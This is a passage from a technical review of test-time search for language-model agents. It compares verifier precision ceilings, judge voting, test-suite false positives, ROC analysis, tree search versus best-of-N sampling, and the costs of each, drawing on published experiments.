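The formula assumes a random choice among accepted attempts. Iyengar proves that if the search submits the highest-scoring attempt instead, the ceiling is the precision at the very top of the score range. In the earlier invented example of thirty attempts, Verifier A accepts 20 attempts at a threshold of 0.5, and 14 of them are correct, so random choice among them has a ceiling of 70%. Nine of the ten attempts in its top group are correct, so submitting the highest-scoring attempt has a ceiling of 90%.

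This helps only if the highest scores are the most reliable ones. Iyengar tested a score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, submitting the top-scoring answer succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same rule was the worse choice, succeeding only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% with a single judge call per answer.

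### Why more judges may not help

Asking an unreliable judge several times and taking a majority vote can correct occasional errors, but not an error that most of the calls share.

Iyengar describes each candidate by its propensity q, the chance that a single judge call accepts it. The majority of k calls, with k odd, accepts the candidate with probability

B_k(q) = P(Binomial(k, q) > k/2)

If each of k judges independently accepts a candidate with probability q, the probability that a majority accepts it approaches 1 as k grows when q is above one half, and 0 when q is below one half. A large panel will therefore almost always accept a wrong answer that a single judge would accept 75% of the time.

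Let T_k and F_k be the true and false positive rates of a majority of k calls. Voting lowers the precision ceiling when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

that is, when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05. One call then accepts 47% of wrong answers and a very large panel accepts 60%. If judges always accept 90% of correct answers and never accept the others, voting can't raise the true positive rate. On a task with p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if every correct answer has q = 0.6, voting raises the true positive rate from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel accepts more wrong answers than one judge would.

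Real judges produced both patterns. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges and treated each call as going to one of them at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The table compares one call with a majority vote of nine calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
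| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks affected | ceiling fell on 61% | ceiling rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling | about 72% for both | 57% to 64% |
| Change in success with 64 attempts | almost none | + 4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra calls mostly wasted compute. They lowered the ceiling on most tasks, but the average stayed the same and success changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, fewer of the wrong answers were accepted by most judges, so voting filtered out more of them.

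Using judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

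Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But a panel comparing pairs of responses in another benchmark was also worth only 2.0 votes. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their individual error rates, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

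Stronger judges can also repeat the errors of weaker ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was tested on 83 cases that Jev, a cheaper grading model, had confidently got wrong. The jury gave Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. A search that used this jury to recheck Jev's most confident verdicts would therefore have caught almost none of these errors. The sample contains only confident errors, so it doesn't show how often the jury is wrong overall. Some of the labels may also be wrong where all four models disagreed with them.

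### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Most test suites give the same result every time, so rerunning them won't expose a wrong program that has already passed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this limits the gain from more attempts on short programming problems. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

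Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. This matters for the hope that a cheap model with many attempts can match an expensive one. If

P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct | its program passes)

then the weak model can't catch up with a single attempt by the strong one, however many programs it writes. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

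They also considered cases where submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting nothing, for example because it introduces a security hole. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile on average only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). At c = 4, the threshold is 80%. The better verifier in the first table has a ceiling of 79%, so it would be better to submit nothing.

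For a single task with a fixed solve rate, the answer is therefore all or nothing. Sampling pays at every N or at none, if compute is free. In a mixed set of tasks, there is a best number of attempts in between, because the agent quickly gets acceptable answers for the easy tasks and the later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and the others as hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. If the tests have rejected everything so far, the next attempt has the following chances:

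| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Chance that the task is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 42% |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 83% |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 97% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues tested four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models and found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good (c = 4). When errors were less harmful, some other models kept improving over many more attempts, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

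Iyengar reanalyzed their data in 2026 and found a seemingly opposite pattern. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between this share and the model's success rate was 0.97. The same pattern appeared on MBPP and CodeContests.

Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two results use different measures. Stroebl and colleagues compare weak and strong models by the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar compares them by the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f in the formula. Both results can be true. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of problems and a strong one 85%, and that they have the two false positive rates above. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, because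 the strong model makes far fewer errors, even though its errors are harder to detect.

A strong model's incorrect programs probably tend to fail on unusual inputs that a short test suite doesn't cover, while a weak model's often fail on ordinary inputs. A test suite that was strict enough for last year's agent may therefore have a higher false positive rate with this year's, particularly on hard tasks where the new agent still fails.

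When a verifier returns scores, adjusting the acceptance threshold for each model is a partial remedy. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still favored the larger model's wrong answers, about what one would expect by chance. The reward models gave higher scores to the larger model's answers, right or wrong, and a higher threshold for that model cancels out the difference.

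A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, and requiring programs to pass more of its tests can't exclude wrong programs that already pass them all. The only way to separate those programs from correct ones is to add tests that they fail.

### What the ROC curve reveals

A verifier's ROC curve plots its true positive rate T against its false positive rate F at every threshold. A very strict threshold accepts almost nothing and gives a point near the origin, while a very lenient one gives a point near the top right. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the success of best-of-N on a task depends only on this curve and the solve rate p.

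Different parts of the curve matter at different values of N. The gain from making two attempts instead of one is

success(2) − success(1) = 2p(1 − p)(AUROC − ½)

so it depends on the verifier only through its AUROC. For a curve that starts at the origin, the limit for large N is

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

where T′(0) is the curve's slope at the origin. This is the precision ceiling again, with the slope in place of τ/f. A large search effectively uses the verifier at its strictest threshold, so only its most confident mistakes matter.

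Two hypothetical verifiers, both with an AUROC of 0.8, illustrate how much the gain from more attempts can depend on the type of verifier error. In this example, half of all attempts are correct. Verifier X accepts 60% of the correct attempts and none of the wrong ones, while verifier Y accepts all of the correct attempts and 40% of the wrong ones. The search submits an accepted attempt at random, or any attempt if the verifier accepts none.

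| Attempts | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 71% |

An experimenter who stopped at two attempts would see no difference between them. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results from a few attempts are compatible with very different limits as the number of attempts grows. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged Qwen3-1.7B's answers to GSM8K problems. They performed equally well as verifiers with few samples, and differed only as the number of samples grew.

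The same work compares best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws attempts until one scores above a threshold. For the same average number of attempts, rejection sampling is at least as accurate when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always indicates a better chance of being correct. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of attempts grows. If the curve isn't concave, the highest scores can be less reliable than slightly lower ones, and best-of-N can then get worse as N grows.

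Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, describe the same loss using Youden's index, J = τ − f. For a search that submits the first accepted attempt, the shortfall from perfect success is

(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s)

Verifiers X and Y both have a Youden's index (J) of 0.6, but Y has a shortfall of 29 points and X has none. They differ because X accepts 30% of attempts (s = 0.3) and Y accepts 70% (s = 0.7). So neither AUROC nor J alone can predict the result of a large search. Mukherjee and colleagues also study selection that may shift the output only a limited distance from what the model normally produces. As they relax this limit, the loss first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally levels off.

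### Telling when sampling has stopped paying

For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the most useful measurement needs no correct answers. It is the share of tasks on which the verifier has accepted nothing so far. On a single task, the most that further attempts can add is

(a / s)(1 − s)^N

In the first table, with f = 0.1, the verifier has a 3.6% chance of accepting none of the first eight attempts, and unlimited further sampling would add 2.9 points. With f = 0.6, unlimited sampling after four attempts would add less than half a point. Once the verifier has accepted an attempt, more attempts can't improve the odds, because choosing at random among accepted attempts succeeds as often as submitting the first one.

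A labelled sample of tasks can show what is limiting the search. If coverage keeps rising with more attempts while the success rate stays flat, the verifier is the limit, and the money is better spent on improving it. If both are flat, the agent has run out of new tasks it can solve. When wrong submissions carry a penalty, it also helps to group the submitted answers by the attempt at which the verifier first accepted one. Further sampling does more harm than good once the precision of the later groups falls below c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong submission relative to the value of a correct one.

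When the search submits the highest-scoring answer, the practitioner has to look at the whole curve of success against the number of attempts. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median curve came within about three points of its best value by ten attempts. But an apparent plateau can be uncertain. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the curve can be drawn from 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in total. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the whole curve is within about three points of the truth took 192,000 answers with a standard method and 79,133 with the paper's own.

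Part of the harm from verifier errors comes from rare wrong answers that score higher than everything else. An answer that appears once in several hundred samples barely affects a search with ten attempts, but it can determine what a search with a thousand attempts selects. A plateau up to 64 attempts therefore doesn't guarantee the same result at 1,000, which is what Dorner and colleagues' proof means in practice.

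For predicting performance on new tasks, labelling more tasks is usually better than labelling more attempts at the same tasks. Bay and Yearick take the formula that Kohli used for judges and apply it to repeated attempts. If the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts at that task provide about as much information about the agent's average success rate as ten independent attempts.

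Verifier error rates also need to be measured separately for each task. On GPQA, judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar used one average rate for all questions, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine judge calls with 64 attempts, about twice the real gain of 4.8. With each question's own rates, it predicted 4.6. Practitioners have to measure these rates again whenever the agent's model changes.

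## Does scoring unfinished work beat choosing among finished attempts?

Tree search scores unfinished work so that it can drop bad branches early. Sceptics think this is rarely worth the effort, and would instead generate several complete attempts and pick one. Complete attempts can run in parallel, without restoring the environment to an earlier state. They are also easier to judge, because software tests can run on a finished patch but usually not on half of one. Scoring errors made partway through also change what the agent does next, whereas an error in the final choice only wastes a good attempt.

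### How accurate the verifier must be

The sceptics' best-known results come from *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared three methods using CodeLlama-13B, a small coding model, which turned plain-language questions into database queries (on Spider and the harder Bird dataset) and wrote short programs for GSM8K arithmetic problems. The simplest method was re-ranking, which is best-of-N with five samples. The second, iterative correction, revised the best candidate for up to ten rounds. The third, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, added one clause of a query or one line of a program at a time.

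To control the verifier's accuracy, Chen and colleagues computed each score s from the correct answer, then replaced some scores at random with 1 − s. At a setting of 0.8, the verifier returned the original score 80% of the time. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at 0.8 and below, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the verifier was perfect. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

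Real verifiers fell short of that standard. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Without any search, CodeLlama-13B got 62.3% right on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

| Verifier | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, reading only | 61.5 | 56.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| The same with execution results | 70.3 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 21.7 |
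| Perfect | 71.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

The tree probably needs a better verifier because it scores more programs. At the 0.8 setting, a wrong program has a one in five chance of looking perfect. Re-ranking scores five programs, so about one wrong program gets through. If a tree scores fifty wrong programs, about ten get through. On Spider, with the best real verifier, the tree got 28 questions wrong that re-ranking got right. In 17 of them, the verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one. Iterative correction got 37 questions wrong that re-ranking got right. In 15 of them, it had already written the correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

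Feedback from the database helped far more than the choice of search method. On Bird, the untrained CodeLlama-13B picked the correct query from a pair only 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. In half of the 50 mistakes that Chen and colleagues examined, it had chosen a query that would not run. When they rejected such queries automatically and showed the model the results of the others, accuracy rose 30.2 points to 79.6%, with 29.4 of those points coming from the rejections. On GSM8K the largest gain was 8.4 points, because a wrong arithmetic program usually still runs.

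The 90% threshold may not hold in other settings, because it comes from tests with random errors, one weak generator and one kind of tree, while real verifiers make systematic errors. The tree search also didn't score unfinished work directly. In early trials, models struggled to judge half-written programs, so the system completed each one several times and gave the new step the best completion's score. Those completions account for most of the running time. A verifier that could judge partial programs directly would make the search much faster, but Chen and colleagues didn't have one in 2024.

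### How errors add up along a path

A search that commits to one branch at each decision has to choose well many times in a row. If it makes an acceptable choice 95% of the time and can't recover from a bad one, it gets through 30 decisions without a mistake only 21% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 74%. Agents can often notice and undo a bad edit, so these figures overstate the chance of failure, but even a small error rate per step may be a problem in a long task.

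Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, studied the problem mathematically. A process verifier scores partial outputs, and the standard way to use one is to choose each next step with probability proportional to

π(step | output so far) · V̂(output with that step)

where π is the model's own probability for the step and V̂ is the verifier's estimate of the value of the result. With exact values, this produces finished outputs in exactly the intended proportions. With approximate values, small errors can accumulate.

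In one example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The verifier is correct except that it overrates any string ending in a by a small fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, the sampler chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of the correct 50%. This bias is hard to see over 100 letters but amounts to nearly five standard deviations over 10,000. In general, the gap between the intended and actual distributions grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length, until it is large. Every string is still valid, so the error in this example distorts the mix of outputs without causing failures.

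Their second example does lower the reward. The model writes zeros and ones, and a sampler with the right values would produce about 73% ones. If the verifier's score arrives one step late, both possible next digits receive the same score, so the sampler chooses at random and writes 50% ones. The late score still shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but only a method that can go back can use that information.

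Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler erase its last step. Their method, VGB, gives stepping back a weight equal to the value of the current partial output, and gives each possible next step a weight equal to the product above. If the verifier rates a partial output at 0.4 but its continuations average only 0.1, the sampler steps back with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If the continuations also averaged 0.4, it would step back half the time. The sampler thus tends to back out of an overrated partial output on its next move. If run for long enough, VGB produces finished outputs in the right proportions even when the intermediate values are wrong, provided that the scores of finished outputs are right.

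In experiments on bracket sequences and Python test cases, VGB matched the intended distribution better than methods without backtracking. Backtracking in these tasks only requires deleting text, but an agent working on a repository or a website has to restore it to its earlier state. The agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

### Guiding software agents

Supporters of intermediate scores can point to agents that improved with them. Koh and colleagues' web agents improved using self-scores, and SWE-Search improved software repair. Antoniades and colleagues tested SWE-Search with five models and reported gains for all of them, with an average relative improvement of 23%. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, went from solving 18.0% of issues to 24.7%. The number of solved issues kept rising as they allowed more search steps, up to 100.

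The value model's written explanations helped as well as its scores. Without the explanations, the agent often repeated nearly the same action when it returned to an earlier state. At first, the value model gave low scores to searches that had found the right file, because it failed to identify what the agent was doing. Separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits reduced this problem.

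The weakness of this evidence is that it compares the search with a single attempt by the same agent, not with several independent attempts for the same money. DeepSeek models allow a rough comparison on the same 300 issues. DeepSeek-V2.5 solved 16.3% in one attempt, and 23.3% when an issue counted as solved if any of up to five candidates from its tree search was correct. In the repeated-sampling experiment by Brown and colleagues, the related DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 29.6% with five independent ones. The models and agent set-ups differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that branches of one tree may be too similar to solve as many issues as independent attempts.

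A learned verifier can guide individual actions without a full search tree. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) studies environments whose state can't easily be saved and restored. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes several next actions, a trained model estimates the value of each, and only the highest-rated one runs. The same model can also choose among finished trajectories. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a GPT-4o agent solved 34% when the model chose among five finished attempts, and 40% when lookahead also guided those attempts, a difference of three tasks. For a Qwen agent that already used lookahead, going from five attempts to ten raised the solve rate by four to five percentage points. The two uses of the verifier seem to complement each other, but the sample is too small to show which gives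 more improvement for the compute it uses.

In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed cost figures. Their system uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to score each action the agent proposes. The action runs unless its score falls below a threshold, in which case the agent proposes alternatives and the Qwen model picks one. To train the Qwen model, Zou and colleagues took 500 successful trajectories by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sampled alternative actions from weak and strong models at each step, and ran those actions. GPT-5.6 then scored them with access to the results.

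The table gives success rates on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with cost relative to a single attempt.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Agent's model chooses among three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Agent's model chooses among three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
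| Trained small model checks selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three finished attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

Selective checking compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps and gained 1.7 points with both agents. The gain is small relative to the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.5 to 1.4 points. For MiniMax, the researchers also chose the threshold using 202 tasks from the same benchmark. The DeepSeek result is less open to this concern because they used one fixed threshold for every version of the verifier. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

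Using the verifier more often lowered the success rate. On the 202 tasks, the agent solved 72.3% when a simpler version of the trained verifier intervened at about one step in 200, but 67.2% when it chose the action at every step. A single attempt solved 68.5%. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned from clearly different actions, while the agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly.

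The timing of the checks also mattered. In a preliminary experiment where MiniMax judged its own proposed actions, checking only the closing phase gave the best result, 76.6%, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%. These are single runs and the differences are small. Still, the agent has nearly finished by the closing phase, so the most useful intermediate checks may be the ones that most resemble checking a finished attempt.

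The sceptics' method, choosing among finished attempts, had a poor verifier in this comparison. When MiniMax chose among its own three attempts, it gained 0.4 of the 6.7 points possible with perfect selection. The method was therefore a poor choice here, but it also had much more room to improve, and the trained verifier in SWE-RM shows that better selectors exist.

### What kind of feedback the search receives

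If poor scores are the problem, the same search should do better with better feedback. *A Study on Leveraging Search and Self-Feedback for Agent Reasoning* (K, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares correct answers with self-generated feedback on GSM8K. Each node in the search tree was a complete solution, which the model criticised, scored and revised. The model's own scores guided the search in every version. One version used the correct answer to decide when to stop and which solution to return. Another ran for ten rounds and returned the solution with the highest self-score.

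| Model | No search | Correct answer stops and selects | Highest self-score selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81.3% | 95.8% | 77.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.6% | 82.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.6% | 96.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.7% | 92.3% | 68.5% |

The trees usually contained a correct solution, but the self-score often failed to identify it. With three of the four models, the search did worse than a single answer. A majority vote over all the answers in the tree, which ignores the scores, beat the single answer with every model.

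The same search also hurt performance on ToolTalk, a set of conversations in which an assistant must decide when to call a tool and with what inputs. Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.71 without search to 0.56 with it. The model tended to invent missing inputs, such as the username "newuser", and didn't catch them in its feedback. Adding worked examples of invented inputs to the feedback prompt raised the score to 0.69, still slightly below the score without search. For Claude 3 Haiku, a separate check of whether the user had supplied each input raised the score to 0.66, compared with 0.64 without search.

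Fixed rewards for completed stages are a more reliable guide to unfinished work than a language model's scores. In *ML-Tool-Bench* (2026), Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues gave agents 61 data-science tools and asked them to enter competitions on the website Kaggle. A good entry can take more than 20 tool calls. One agent used LATS, in which a language model scores the work so far. A second used tree search with rewards for ten stages, such as loading the training data, removing missing values and writing a valid submission, and ordinary code checked whether each stage was complete. A third received a reward only for training a model or producing a submission. A fourth searched each stage separately, with only the relevant tools available.

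They tested GPT-4.1-mini on six competitions, scored on Kaggle's public leaderboards. The table gives medians across the competitions.

| Method | Share of runs with a valid result | Leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One run without branching | 0.35 | 0 |
| LATS, model's scores | 0.35 | 0 |
| Tree, final rewards only | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tree, rewards for ten stages | 0.70 | 18.3 |
| Tree for each stage, relevant tools only | 0.65 | 20.8 |

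Chittepu and colleagues found that the model's scores became inconsistent as the record of the run grew longer, and that LATS cost about 3.5 times as much as the two better methods. The comparison with LATS doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the other trees also received written explanations when a stage failed. But the tree with only final rewards received those explanations too, and it did worst of all. The explanations alone therefore can't account for the improvement, and the stage rewards probably mattered a great deal.

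These rewards work because someone can list the stages of a data-science entry in advance, which isn't possible for a Django bug. Even on the data-science tasks, an agent that simply wrote code, ran it and revised it did better than all the tree searches.

When nobody has listed the stages, the model can propose them. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, have the model split a task into a tree of subgoals and supply a check for each one. A candidate n then receives the following score for goal g:

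s(n, g) = α · V_g(n) + (1 − α) · (average of s(n, g′) over the subgoals g′ of g)

Here V_g(n) is the result of the check for g, between 0 and 1, and α is the weight of the goal itself. A goal without subgoals scores V_g(n). Suppose fixing the Django bug has three subgoals: reproduce the error, find the faulty function, and make the reproduction pass. An agent that has done the first two has not fixed the bug, but with α = 0.5 it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33, while an agent that has done none of them scores 0.

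The system also combines parts of different candidates, and the subgoals help it pick candidates that solve different parts of the task. When Xu and colleagues used the search to generate training examples for logic puzzles, removing the subgoal scores eliminated the benefit. They also compared the full search with majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search, using the same compute per problem. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-14B solved 49.4% with the full search, 46.7% with majority voting and 43.3% with Monte Carlo tree search. With the two smaller Qwen3 models, the full search was at most 1.1 points ahead of the better alternative. On programming problems, it led by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

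This comparison controls compute better than most, but it doesn't quite test scoring unfinished work. The candidates in both the mathematics and programming experiments were complete solutions, so the subgoals gave partial credit to finished drafts. Majority voting is also a weak baseline for programs, and the selectors that run tests on finished programs would have been a stronger one.

### Predicting failure and preventing it

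An accurate intermediate score may still be useless if the agent responds badly to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict from a step whether the run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, at most three times per run.

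On HotPotQA, no form of intervention improved any of the three agents. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the least harmful version. Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, and GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% at best. Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After one rollback, it often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

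Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with a simple calculation. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

Δ = p · r − (1 − p) · d

so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a 50-task ALFWorld trial with Qwen3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so intervention was expected to help, and on the full set of 202 tasks it raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the same rates would lower success by 22 points.

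The critic's AUROC comes from 1,372 samples, but the test set had only 21 distinct tasks, and the label was the final outcome of the run. As with the pooled figures for other predictors, the score may largely reflect recognising hard tasks, which doesn't show whether undoing the last action would help. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 51% with the critic's interventions, barely above the 49% it scored with equally frequent random ones.

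A better predictor wouldn't remove the limit entirely. Vasudev and colleagues estimated what would happen if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, and compared this with always choosing the better of two finished attempts.

| Agent on HotPotQA | No critic | Rollback with perfect prediction | Perfect choice of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
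| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

This result favours the sceptics, although two full attempts take more compute than one attempt with a few corrections. The corrections were also crude, telling the agent that something was wrong but not what. *CAFE* (2026) describes a more ambitious approach that trains one model both to search and to criticise its searches, so that it learns when to ask for feedback and how to use it.

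A tree search avoids some of this damage because it keeps the original branch, so the agent can return to a step if the critic was wrong about it. A rollback discards the step, and a warning stays in the agent's input for the rest of the run. Low scores therefore do less harm when they only lower a branch's priority than when they end it. This is especially true early in a run, when agents' stated confidence barely predicts success.

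### Greedy search with a reliable score

An agent doing machine-learning research can measure the result of every experiment it runs, which guides search much better than a language model's opinion. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared search strategies in this setting. Six agents tried to improve existing code on 18 research tasks, all using GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. The final score, measured on a hidden test set, is the improvement over the original code as a fraction of the possible range.

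| Agent | Search strategy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keep a change only if it helps | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates improving and debugging | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, pursued independently | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

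The best tree search did no better on average, even with measured results to guide it, than a greedy agent that keeps one version of the code and discards every change that doesn't help. The greedy agent ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth where they rarely did, because it rejected every change that didn't bring an immediate gain.

Zou, Lam and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and opens several branches once progress stalls. This design is appealing because it avoids the extra compute of a wider search while the greedy one is still working. The agent reached 0.208, but they designed it after studying results on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs a test on new ones.

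These results don't support independent attempts either, since AI Scientist v1, the agent closest to that approach, tied for last place. On tasks where progress accumulates, intermediate scores are valuable because the agent can use them to choose which version to build on, which doesn't require a large tree. The agents also differed in their prompts and memory, so the ranking can't be attributed to the shape of the search alone.

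### What a fair test would need

No experiment described here compares well-guided tree search with well-chosen independent attempts on realistic agent tasks, using the same amount of compute for each. Yao's Lean experiment came close to this comparison and found that a single continuous agent beat both tree searches, but it had no best-of-N condition.

A fair test first has to count all the costs. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues give formulas for this. If one attempt costs C₀ = x + y, where x is the cost of the model's input and y that of its output, then choosing among n finished attempts costs about

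n · C₀ + C_out

where C_out is the cost of the final judgement. Choosing among n proposed actions during a run costs about

(1 − z) · { x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy) } + C_gate

Here c is the share of steps at which the system compares actions, and z is the fraction by which better actions shorten the run. α is the discounted price of input that the provider has already processed, β is the cost of the verifier's output relative to the agent's, and C_gate is the cost of deciding which steps to check. With x four times y, α = 0.2, β = 2 and three actions at every step, the run costs 2.9 times as much as a plain attempt if it doesn't get shorter. It would have to be 66% shorter to break even, but the largest measured reduction was 19%. A tree that costs 2.9 times as much as one attempt should therefore be compared with the best of about three attempts.

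The same verifier should judge finished work in both the tree search and the independent attempts. Otherwise, a good process verifier may do better only because the verifier choosing among finished attempts was poor, as may have happened in the *SWE-Verifier* comparison. Where the tree search gives the agent written feedback, one version of the independent attempts should pass on comparable notes from earlier attempts. A third condition should run the same tree search with random scores. If it did as well as the search with real scores, the benefit would come from branching rather than from the scores.

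Researchers should also report coverage alongside the final success rate, to show whether a method fails to find correct patches or fails to submit them. If independent attempts have higher coverage on the same budget, the tree search is dropping good branches or exploring too narrowly. Researchers should run the test at several budgets, from the equivalent of about two attempts to at least 32, because the better method can change as the budget grows. They should also include the time and money needed to restore earlier states, which token counts leave out.

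## What happens when search optimises against a flawed score

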